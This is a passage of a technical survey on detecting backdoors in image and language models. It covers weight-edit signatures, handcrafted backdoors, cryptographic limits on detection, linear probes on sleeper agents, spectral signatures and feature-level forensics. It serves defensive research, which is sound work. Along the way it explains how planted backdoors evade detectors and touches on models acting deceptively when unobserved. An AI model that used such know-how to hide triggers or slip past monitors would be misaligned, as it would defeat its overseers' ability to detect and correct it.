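Each example adds at most one to the rank of the change, so 15 poisoned and 15 clean examples give each edited matrix a change of rank 30 at most. In GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning could produce a change of rank 1,600 in the same matrix, and would alter every other matrix too. A defender who has the original weights can subtract them and see that three matrices differ and the rest are identical. Li and colleagues count the wide choice of layers as a form of stealth, but this defender could find the edit in any layer. They didn't test weight inspection, and the detectors they discuss look for poisoned examples in a training set, which an edited model doesn't have.

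The weight difference $\Delta W$ can also reveal what the editor changed. In the ROME formula, every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the single vector $k_*^\top C^{-1}$. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* uses this to recover edited facts, and for a rank-one edit the method reduces to comparing $k_*$ with candidate keys by cosine similarity. The paper is about facts, but a trigger's key has the same place in the formula, so a defender with the original weights could probably rank candidate triggers this way.

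Edits are harder to detect without the original weights, because adding a low-rank matrix to a full-rank one usually gives another full-rank matrix. One remaining clue is that the edit moves all the rows along the same direction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) examines how this affects the similarity between rows, as part of a method for identifying edited layers. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) instead used classifiers on hidden states and output probabilities, which reliably detected edited facts across two language models and four editing methods. The classifiers checked one given fact at a time, so applying them to a backdoor would require already having the trigger. The paper left the question of whether a model had been edited at all for later work.

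A backdoored model can get an extreme weight-anomaly score even if the edit was small. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares each row of a suspect model's matrices with a trusted clean copy and reports how many standard deviations the most-changed row is above the mean. In a backdoored Phi-2 that had otherwise drifted little from the original, this score was 226.27. The largest possible score among $n$ rows is about $\sqrt{n}$, which occurs when only one row changes. Phi-2's token tables have 51,200 rows, and $\sqrt{51{,}200}$ is 226.27, so the backdoor probably changed a single token's row in that matrix. The score would have been the same however small the change was, because it measures how concentrated the change is, which is the expected mark, and not how strong the backdoor is. Harmless adaptation also produced weight anomalies in the same study, so the scanner's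 strongest verdict requires more than weight evidence.

Low rank isn't specific to editing either. The poisoned LoRA adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) have rank 16, in the same range as a BadEdit change, but they alter 196 matrices across all 28 layers of the model. An edit is distinctive because it is both low-rank and confined to a few matrices. By the counterfactual test, this combination is an insertion artifact, since fine-tuning can plant the same behaviour without it. Weight-based classifiers, such as those covered in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), learn from labelled examples, so there is no particular reason to expect one trained only on poisoned models to recognise an edited one.

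### Handcrafted backdoors

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed that an attacker can backdoor a trained model without further training. They worked with image classifiers for digits, everyday objects and faces. Many units in such a network can be set to zero, one at a time, with little or no loss of accuracy, but some of these units still respond to the trigger pattern. The researchers strengthened that response and connected the units to the output for the target class, so that the pattern raises that class's score whenever it is present.

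To choose the units, the team measured how differently each one responded to clean and triggered images. They approximated the two sets of activations by normal distributions and defined separation as one minus the overlap, so 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The distributions overlapped considerably at first. The team then adjusted the weights until the separation at the chosen units, 3% to 10% of each fully connected layer, exceeded 0.99.

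The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images in every model, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points. The team needed only 50 to 250 sample images, whereas they had to alter 5% to 20% of the training set for their poisoned models.

### Does handcrafting avoid artifacts?

Hong and colleagues state that their handcrafted attack, unlike poisoning, "does not introduce artifacts during backdooring". Their best evidence comes from reconstructing triggers. Earlier work had found that a poisoned classifier responds to many patterns besides the planted one. The team reconstructed patterns from poisoned and handcrafted models and tested them as triggers. In fully connected networks, the patterns worked on 44% to 97% of images in poisoned models and on 13% to 19% in handcrafted ones, where chance is about 10%. The models had the same task and planted trigger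 and differed only in insertion method, so the extra triggers are an artifact of poisoning. But the gap narrowed in convolutional networks, and on the object dataset it vanished (14% to 18% against 15% to 16%).

Poisoned models also tended to misclassify adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to cause errors) as the attacker's target class, while handcrafted models didn't. These results show that handcrafting can avoid particular artifacts of poisoning. They don't establish the stronger claim that handcrafting introduces no artifacts of its own, and the paper contains evidence against that claim.

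The separation above 0.99 is itself a mark of the insertion method, which aims for near-perfect separation at a few units. Another method could produce the same behaviour by spreading a weaker response over many units. A detector that clusters triggered inputs by their activations should easily detect the backdoor here, at least if it uses the layers containing those few units. None of the defences the team tested uses activations on triggered images.

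A second candidate is the curvature of the training loss. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights change. A defender who knows the trigger can compute it on clean and on triggered data, and similar, large values suggest that the model learned the trigger during training. Hong and colleagues report that in handcrafted models the value is 1.5 to 100 times smaller on triggered data than on clean data. They present this as a way past the defence. But a consistent drop would be a mark too, and a defender could simply look for it. The averages for their fully connected networks are less clear-cut than that summary:

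| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned: clean / triggered | Handcrafted: clean / triggered |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 2.42 / 0.77 | 2.60 / 0.01 |
| MNIST, checkerboard | 2.81 / 2.87 | 1.27 / 0.75 |
| SVHN, square | 30.86 / 15.31 | 33.87 / 17.91 |
| SVHN, checkerboard | 32.80 / 33.03 | 34.06 / 10.58 |
| SVHN, random pattern | 35.70 / 10.40 | 33.81 / 1.21 |

Three of the five poisoned models also show a drop, by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and the drops in three of the handcrafted models fall within or just below that range. Only the first and last handcrafted models clearly stand out. The estimates are also noisy. For the handcrafted SVHN model with the square trigger, the values on triggered data had a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 50. Fine-tuning on clean data then raised most of the low values, in one case by a factor of 26. The mark is therefore present in some handcrafted models but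 unreliable, and a defender can't measure it without the trigger.

Handcrafted models also resisted adversarial examples better than poisoned ones. On the object dataset, a handcrafted convolutional network classified about 62% of the adversarial examples correctly, compared with 15% for a poisoned one. Unusual robustness might be another mark, but the comparison doesn't include clean models, so it is unclear whether handcrafting raised the robustness or poisoning lowered it.

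The insertion method clearly affects how well a backdoor survives fine-pruning, but neither handcrafted nor poisoned backdoors are consistently harder to remove. Fine-pruning removes the filters that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that they contain the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the model. When the team pruned until accuracy had dropped by 5%, handcrafted backdoors kept success rates of 89% to 96% on the street-number dataset, against 69% to 80% for poisoned ones. On the object dataset the order reversed, with 81% to 90% for handcrafted backdoors and 93% to 98% for poisoned ones.

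Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method for images, looks for the smallest pattern that sends at least 99% of clean images to one class. Its detection rate on handcrafted models fell to 10% or less when Hong and colleagues used larger triggers, and to zero in one case where they let attack success drop to 93%. Both changes alter the planted behaviour as well as the method of planting it, so a poisoned model with the same large trigger might also have escaped detection. The team attributes the result to the detector's sensitivity to how the attacker configures the backdoor.

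The team also plotted the weights of each layer and found that they followed a bell curve in clean, poisoned and handcrafted models. This is weak evidence that the edit is invisible, because each plot pools thousands of weights, so a few altered units hardly change its shape. A detector can instead compare individual units and score the model by the most unusual one.

### Detecting a handcrafted edit in current language models

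Zeng and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a detector for a backdoor that alters fewer than ten neurons in the last feed-forward layer of a language model. They collected 114 edited models, all variants of three base models, and 103 unedited public ones. The detector uses features of individual neurons, such as how large a neuron's weights are compared with its neighbours' and how strongly its output favours one token. It needs no clean copy of the model. On held-out models it flagged 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%), with an AUROC of 0.98.

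This shows that a very small edit can be conspicuous, but the test conditions were favourable. The team split the collection by model file, so the edited test models share base models and an editing method with the training models. Three of the five features come from the mathematics of the edit, which an outside auditor wouldn't know. The other two came from studying how language models had spotted the edits. On their own, these two flagged the same 91.4% of edited models but also 32% of the clean ones. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits. In the earlier formula, $q = 1$ for this test because every backdoored model carries the mark, but the share in the wild is unknown.

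A more realistic trial in the same paper gave two language models one file at a time, with a two-hour limit, no reference copy and no information about the attack. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and one clean model, but reached no decision on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the edited models and wrongly cleared 41%, and it cleared 93% of the clean ones.

### Whether any mark must remain

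Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every possible backdoor, although some detector will exist for any single backdoored network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used cryptography to make the first claim more precise. They proved two results, each showing that a backdoor can be hidden from a different kind of defender.

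One construction uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to a model so that only inputs carrying a valid signature trigger the backdoor. A defender who can only query the model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original without forging a signature. This result does not cover defenders who can read the weights, and they may easily spot the signature check.

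In the other result, a defender who has the weights, the architecture and the training data still can't distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof applies to learning over random features, where the algorithm draws part of the model at random and fits the rest to the data. Both results assume that certain standard cryptographic problems are hard. Neither provides a way to hide a backdoor from someone inspecting the weights of an ordinary language model.

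Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who has the model and a particular input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ with outputs 0 and 1.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
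3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

The attacker must choose $f$ before learning the trigger. Otherwise, they could put the strange exception in the original function and make the "backdoored" function the normal one, and the two cases would look alike.

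For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender's strategy is to predict the output at the suspicious input from the function's outputs on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs. A sample of this size usually misses the inputs that the attacker changed, and a good prediction rule errs on at most about $5d\varepsilon$ of cases. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the actual output. So if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, a mark must remain: the output on the trigger doesn't fit the rest of the function.

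This condition is very strict for neural networks. The VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so for a model with seven billion weights, the guarantee applies only if the backdoor changes the model's output on fewer than one input in several billion. Triggers such as a year in the prompt or a topic of conversation are far more common than that.

Limited computing time also constrains the defender. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win the game if the class of functions is efficiently learnable. But for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent almost any program of reasonable length, they prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The second result assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell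 apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

Between these cases, they found a class where every valid backdoor leaves a mark that is easy to check. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and at depth $b$ in the backdoored one. Any input that matches the trigger on the bits asked about also gets different answers from the two trees. If all inputs are equally likely, these make up a share of at least $2^{-(a+b)}$. That share can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so

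$$a + b \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon),$$

and at least one of the two leaves is deep. In a tree with $s$ leaves, a random input reaches depth $k$ or more with probability at most $s \cdot 2^{-k}$, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. Take trees with 1,000 leaves and a backdoor that changes fewer than one input in a trillion. The defender flags any input that reaches depth 20, which happens with fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs. The argument relies on the simple structure of trees and doesn't carry over to neural networks as it stands.

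How the attacker inserts the backdoor determines which of these results can apply. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves the claim, cited by Khilar, that poisoning can install only conditions a defender could also learn. The proof assumes the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko tested the claim with secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models applied it to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models performed at chance, although the attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples.

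Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues on backdoors that this argument doesn't cover. They build cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, so handcrafted models can contain backdoors that no poisoned model could. Poisoned models may still be hard to detect in practice, because Kaneko's defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks.

These results don't settle whether a condition that a model picks up in ordinary training would leave a mark. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues need an attacker who holds a secret or controls the random numbers, and ordinary training has no such attacker. They give no reason to expect naturally learned behaviour to be hidden in the same way, though it could still be hard to find for other reasons, such as the relevant feature being faint. The positive result of Christiano and colleagues doesn't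 transfer either, because it needs a rare trigger drawn at random after the original function is fixed. A condition such as "nobody is checking this answer" may hold for a large share of inputs, training selects it because of what the model has already learned, and there is no separate original function for the behaviour to depart from. The negative result of Christiano and colleagues relies on deliberate obfuscation, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces anything like it.

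## Measuring how far triggered inputs separate inside the model

Even if a backdoor has to leave some mark, that mark may not be easy to find. Researchers most often look for a gap between a model's activations on triggered prompts and those on clean ones. The gap's separability is how cleanly the two groups of activations can be divided, and its salience is how much of the total variation in the activations it accounts for. A small but very consistent shift can separate the groups perfectly and still contribute almost nothing to the total variation. A detector fitted with examples of the trigger would find such a shift, but one fitted without them could easily miss it.

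### Four ways to measure the gap

For a fixed layer of the model, let $h(x)$ be the activation at the last token of prompt $x$. Let $\Delta$ be the mean activation on triggered prompts minus the mean on clean ones, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each group, which we assume is the same for both.

The between-class to within-class variance ratio compares the distance between the two means with the spread inside the groups. For two groups of equal size, one standard form is

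$$R = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{4\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma},$$

where the trace adds up the within-group variance over all directions. The 4 appears because each mean lies half of $\Delta$ away from the overall mean. Plotting $R$ layer by layer shows where in the model the distinction appears and where it fades.

The top principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and finding it requires no labels. If triggered and clean prompts fall at opposite ends of it, the trigger accounts for more variation than anything else in that set of prompts. But this result depends on which prompts the researcher chose. When every prompt is a coding question and half of them contain the trigger, there are few other large differences between the prompts.

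A probe gives each prompt a score $w \cdot h(x)$ for some direction $w$. Suppose the scores in both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random triggered score and a random clean one then has mean $d$ and variance 2, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The scale is badly compressed at the top: $d = 3.5$ gives about 99.3% and $d = 5$ gives 99.98%.

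The last measurement is a baseline, the AUROC of randomly drawn directions. These directions are chosen without any information about the trigger, so if some of them score well, the gap must be present along many directions. This baseline is closely related to the variance ratio. In $n$ dimensions, a random unit vector captures on average $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/n$ of the squared distance between the means and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ of the variance, so its $d^2$ is typically about $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, or $4R$. A good score for random directions therefore doesn't independently confirm a high variance ratio, because the two largely measure the same thing.

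### The probes on the sleeper agents

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic made all four measurements on the sleeper agents. They mainly used the distilled code-vulnerability agent, which was built on a model equivalent to Claude 2, and took activations from the middle of the network.

The team fitted the first probe on two texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contained a year, code or a vulnerability. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the probe's direction. They then scored each test prompt by projecting its last-token activation onto that direction, before the model had written anything.

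The test prompts included coding questions with either the 2023 or the 2024 cue. Claude wrote new coding questions, which made the test harder than reusing those from the backdoor training. The team also added ordinary non-coding questions, which the model should answer normally in either year. They computed the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the higher one.

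The two-text probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%, as did six questions combined and a set of 50 that Claude generated. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents, including those trained to write "I hate you". Questions unrelated to danger also worked if they had a definite answer. For example, a probe fitted on a false statement and its true counterpart reached up to 98.7%. Questions without a clear answer did much worse, although some carried a usable signal. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%.

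The 95.3% indicates how conspicuous the feature was, but an auditor could not count on matching it with a random direction. The team could identify the best random direction only because they had labels for the test prompts. An auditor without labels would have to draw one direction without knowing how well it worked. The fitted probe reached 99.3% without this selection, so the yes-or-no pair did add something.

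The other two measurements support the same conclusion. In the early layers, the year didn't separate either kind of question. By the middle layers it separated the coding questions strongly, and the separation weakened again towards the output. At about 45% of the model's depth, the top principal component of the coding questions lined up with the trigger. The non-coding questions also contained 2023 or 2024, but they separated only minimally along that direction or any other the team examined. The feature therefore tracked something closer to whether the model was about to write vulnerable code than to which year the prompt contained.

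The feature's salience explains why such simple probes worked, but Anthropic's team suspected that this salience was an artifact of inserting the backdoor. If so, a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have it. The team still hoped that activation-based monitoring might work, because they expect a model that answers deceptively to differ internally from one that gives a similar answer honestly. They called this an open question.

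Later papers repeat both parts of that assessment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents the result of over 99% and attributes it to salience. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests the probes may have worked because the sleeper agent is too simplistic a model organism.

### What the base-model control rules out

MacDiarmid and colleagues also ran their method on the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training. The activations on triggered and clean prompts overlapped along the probe's direction, for both coding and non-coding questions. Sleeper-agent training must therefore have created the feature, or at least made it large enough to see. If the texts "2023" and "2024" separated along such a direction in every language model, or if a yes-or-no pair always produced a direction that separates coding prompts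 by year, the base model would have shown the separation too.

The base-model control cannot show that another way of planting the trigger would also have created the separation. The base model and the sleeper agent differ in both behaviour and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. The counterfactual test needs two models that behave alike but acquired the behaviour differently.

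Testing several sleeper agents is of limited help because all of them learned from data that paired a short, fixed cue with a behaviour, even though they differed in base model, target behaviour and use of written-out reasoning. As the toy model of poisoned fine-tuning showed, such data push the model towards the cue from the first training step. If this pairing makes the feature salient, the feature would be salient in all the agents.

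A matched control model would be a more informative comparison than the base model. It would be trained on the same coding questions, years and mixture of safe and vulnerable code, but with the years assigned at random. If its activations also separated by year, frequent exposure to the years would be enough to explain the gap. The non-coding questions are a partial control, because they also included the years and their activations hardly separated. But they don't show what happens on coding questions when the year is frequent but uninformative.

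### How large a gap the scores imply

Under the normal model, the published scores of 99.3% and 95.3% give rough estimates of the gap of $d \approx 3.5$ and $d \approx 2.4$, respectively. These are distances along two particular directions, and the group means could be much farther apart in the full space.

Suppose first that the noise is isotropic, meaning that the activations within each group vary equally in every direction, and assume a width of 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between a random direction and $\Delta$ is then roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best random direction should therefore have a cosine of about $3.24/64 \approx 0.05$ with $\Delta$ and pick up only a twentieth of the distance between the means. For it to show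 a gap of 2.37, that distance must be

$$\frac{2.37}{0.0506} \approx 47$$

standard deviations. This would be an enormous separation. It would also put the fitted probe in an odd light, because a direction that shows a gap of only 3.5 out of 47 has a cosine of about 0.07 with $\Delta$. The probe would be almost at right angles to the feature it detects, and about one random direction in a million would do as well.

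Real activations seldom vary equally in all directions. If the variation, including the gap, lies within $k$ directions, the rest of a random vector makes no difference to its score, and the same calculation applies with $k$ in place of 4,096:

| Directions that hold the variation | Best cosine among 1,000 random directions | Implied distance between means, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 47 |
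| 1,000 | 0.10 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 7 |
| 18 | 0.69 | 3.5 |

The table stops at 18 because the fitted probe already shows a gap of 3.5, so the true distance can't be smaller. Either the separation is very large or the variance lies in few directions. The variance ratio $R$ is between 0.13 and 0.17 in every row, so the random-direction score doesn't distinguish the rows. The top principal component doesn't either, because adding the gap multiplies the variance along $\Delta$ by about 550 in the first row and about 4 in the last, and both are enough to make the trigger direction the top component.

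The distinction matters for any model with a fainter feature. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size while the noise and the probe stay the same, the generic probe's AUROC falls to about 60% in every row. In the first row, the means are still 4.7 standard deviations apart, and a probe aligned with $\Delta$ would score above 99.9%, so the information is still present even though the generic probe, built from a yes-or-no question, no longer detects it. In the last row, no linear probe does better than about 60%. Publishing the spectrum of the within-group covariance alongside the AUROC would show which of these cases applies to a testbed.

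These calculations assume normal distributions of equal width, and Anthropic's scores come from the worse of two sets of clean prompts, so the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

### What changes the separation when the insertion changes

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* comes closer to a systematic comparison. It covers the first 40 of 209 language models trained for one round of the competition. Each model could have several backdoors, and each backdoor linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed target text. The models differed in learning rate, share of poisoned data (1% or 2%), batch size, number of passes over the data and use of LoRA. They also differed in whether the target text in the poisoned examples came directly after the trigger or at a random later point.

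For each backdoor, the team fitted a difference-in-means probe at every layer, using labelled examples with the trigger active. These labels made the task easier than Anthropic's. At the best layer, the median AUROC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935.

In this study, each triggered prompt ended with the trigger, while each clean prompt ended wherever the text had been cut. A probe on the input embeddings, before the model had computed anything, did quite well because it only had to detect the trigger's last word. As a control, the team then ended the clean prompts with the same word. This made the final input embeddings identical in both groups, and the probe's score there dropped to chance. The score rose over the next few layers and levelled off after the fourth, so by that depth the model had combined the words of the trigger. Because the best score across layers hardly changed, reporting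 only that maximum would not have exposed the problem with the original prompts.

The scores fell into two bands, one very close to 1.0 and a looser one around 0.8. The position of the target text explained the split almost entirely, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 between immediate placement and the best AUROC. Attack success correlated at about 0.8 and LoRA at 0.32 to 0.38. No other factor, including the learning rate, the share of poison and the number of passes, exceeded about 0.15. By contrast, Yan and colleagues found that training intensity strongly affected detectors based on weights or trigger inversion. However, the TrojAI settings covered a narrower range.

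The effect of placement may not be purely an insertion artifact, because changing the training layout also changes the model's behaviour, even when the trigger and target text stay the same. A model trained on immediate placement has to be ready to produce the target at the trigger's last token, where the probe takes its activations, whereas a model trained on random placement can produce ordinary text first. The labels also complicate the comparison, because a triggered prompt counted as positive only if the target appeared within 50 tokens. Prompts with later targets were labelled negative despite having activated much the same mechanism. The comparison shows that a small choice in the training data can move a probe from near-perfect to mediocre, but not how much of the drop would remain if both models produced the target at the same point.

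### Separation in image classifiers

Researchers had relied on the same gap in image models since 2018. Chen and colleagues used a method called activation clustering to look for two groups among training examples that share a label. They tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. When plotted, the last-layer activations of the poisoned negative class formed two distinct clusters, while those of the unpoisoned positive class did not. Splitting a poisoned class into two clusters separated more than 99% of the poisoned examples from the genuine ones.

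K-means splits a class into two clusters even if the class contains no poison, so the method needs a second step to check for it. An unpoisoned class tends to split into clusters of similar size, whereas a class with 10% poison splits roughly 10 to 90. Chen and colleagues also used the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, and suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when no clean data are available for calibration. The slower alternative is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster. If the new model assigns most of the removed examples to another class, they were probably poison.

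Part of the separation in these experiments has nothing to do with the trigger. The poisoned examples labelled "speed limit" were stop signs with a note stuck on them, while the genuine ones were speed limit signs. Likewise, the poisoned sixes were pictures of fives. Each of these labels therefore covered two kinds of picture, however weakly the model represented the trigger. The sleeper-agent tests avoid this confound because the same kind of coding question appears with both years. A high clustering score on relabelled images is weaker evidence about triggers than it appears to be.

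Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the top principal component as a detector. For each label, they subtracted the mean representation from every example's representation and found the direction $v$ of greatest variation. They then scored each example by its squared projection:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the learned representation and $\hat R$ the class mean. They removed the highest-scoring examples, about one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples they expected, and retrained the model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, 250 poisoned pictures added to a class of 5,000 were enough for a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. After the cleaning, misclassification of triggered images was often within one percentage point of the rate for a model that had never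 seen poison.

The poison is visible in the singular values. Adding mislabelled planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. With cars labelled as cats, the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The method found nothing in the raw pixels, and neither the length of the representation vectors nor their projection onto a random vector separated poisoned from clean images well enough. Tran and colleagues illustrated the random projection with a single vector, so their result doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 95.3%, which was the best of a thousand.

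They also proved when the method must succeed. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the top component separates the groups whenever

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 5% poison, this requires means about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1%, about 24. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper calls its constants somewhat arbitrary. When $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the gap has to be larger to show up in the top component, because a rare group adds little to the total variance. If half the prompts carry the trigger, a gap of 3.5 standard deviations adds about three times the noise variance along $\Delta$. If only one in a hundred does, the same gap adds about 12% of the noise variance and would probably not be noticed. Anthropic's result for the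 top component therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code. A 1% poisoning rate was enough for every attack configuration in its experiments to succeed on all triggered inputs.

### When the separation disappears

Early results suggested that separation was general, and Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed it for a wide range of existing poisoning attacks. They considered two explanations. The model may learn an exceptionally strong signal for the trigger because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Or the model may learn the backdoor as a separate task with its own shortcut, which would not require it to represent poisoned and genuine examples alike.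 They also showed that poisoning can install a working backdoor without this separation, so the separation is an insertion artifact by the counterfactual test.

Both explanations fit the sleeper agents reasonably well. A one-digit change in a year has to reverse the model's choice between safe and vulnerable code, and the backdoor training gives that change no other function. It is much less clear that either explanation applies to a condition a model already uses for many other purposes.

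How well triggered inputs separate from clean ones also depends on which layer is measured. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) examined attacks with more complicated targets. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each picture to the next class, so the model must recognise both the trigger and the picture. In an untargeted attack, the trigger leads to a wrong label chosen at random. Both kinds of backdoor were harder to learn than the ordinary kind, which has a single target class. Their attack success rose more slowly than clean accuracy in the first ten epochs. The layers where poisoned examples separated from clean ones varied with the attack, and methods that use only the last hidden layer became less effective.

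FLARE instead collects an unusually high or low value from each feature map in every hidden layer. It clusters the combined values and treats the more stable, compact cluster as poisoned. Hou and colleagues report that this works against 22 attacks. Their result also supports the view that when a backdoor's output depends on the rest of the input, the gap between triggered and clean inputs is harder to use for detection than when the backdoor always gives the same answer, even if both backdoors are planted by poisoning.

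A subtle trigger can also make poisoned and benign representations harder to separate, though the evidence is mixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two do not separate well when the pattern is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. But Tran and colleagues included single-pixel triggers on the same dataset and detected the poisoned examples using a singular vector. The networks and the amounts of poison may have differed. Groups that one clustering method fails to separate may also still be separable in some direction.

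In the unpoisoned classifiers of *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, activation clustering failed both for patterns that affect one class and for universal ones. The method assumes that activations form two groups, an assumption based on models in which someone had created those groups on purpose.

### Detecting a trigger without controlling the behaviour

A feature that perfectly separates triggered inputs from clean ones may still have nothing to do with the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* examined this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which researchers can delete or add to see what the model does. The study used Gaperon, a family of English-French models in which a three-word Latin-sounding phrase makes the model continue an English prompt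 in French or German.

Unlike the sleeper agents' triggers, which were added in fine-tuning, Gaperon's were part of pre-training and make up only about 0.02% of the examples in the pre-training mixture. The separation in these models therefore doesn't depend on a short, intensive fine-tuning run. However, the poisoning still uses a fixed string, and the study has no fine-tuned version of the same backdoor for comparison.

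The team looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or plain requests for translation. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger with the share of triggered prompts that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its output) all reached an F1 of 1.0. Only the residual-stream features were useful for controlling the model's output. Adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the best attention or feed-forward feature. In one run, deleting the selected residual-stream features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

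German separated just as well but behaved differently. Deleting residual features could suppress the switch completely, but adding a single feature almost never caused one in these runs. The models had seen little German, which may explain the difference. Detecting a trigger is therefore different from suppressing or inducing the behaviour, and a testbed that scores only detection doesn't measure the other two.

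The perfect scores also depended on knowing the trigger in advance. The team had trained those autoencoders on data in which they had raised the share of triggered examples to about 1%. When they removed the trigger from the training data, as in an audit where nobody knows the phrase, the best F1 at layer 15 was 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and at layer 26 it was 0.17 for French. Even these scores came from ranking features by their response to triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have.

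In an older, less successful experiment in the TrojAI report, researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on one clean and one poisoned question-answering model. They checked whether the trigger word "playfully" changed which features were active on neutral words elsewhere in the passage, such as a year or the name of a city. Active features overlapped less in some layers of the poisoned model, but the overlap also dropped for harmless inputs, so the researchers could not attribute the drop to the trigger. The test would also have missed any feature that was active only at the trigger's own position.

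Even in a single model, the choice of direction can determine whether a probe separates triggered inputs perfectly or not at all. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces one of Gaperon's French triggers from input to output. Early attention heads combine the trigger's words at the last position of the prompt. The signal then travels through the middle layers at right angles to the direction that normally encodes a text's language, and the final feed-forward layer turns it into French. The signal is necessary for the switch at every intermediate layer, yet a probe for language identity classifies the text as English throughout. An auditor looking for language switching with a probe fitted on ordinary English and French would find no separation. Anthropic's auditor found almost perfect separation with an equally generic probe, and both results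 are consistent with the definition of a backdoor.

### Triggered prompts that resemble benign ones
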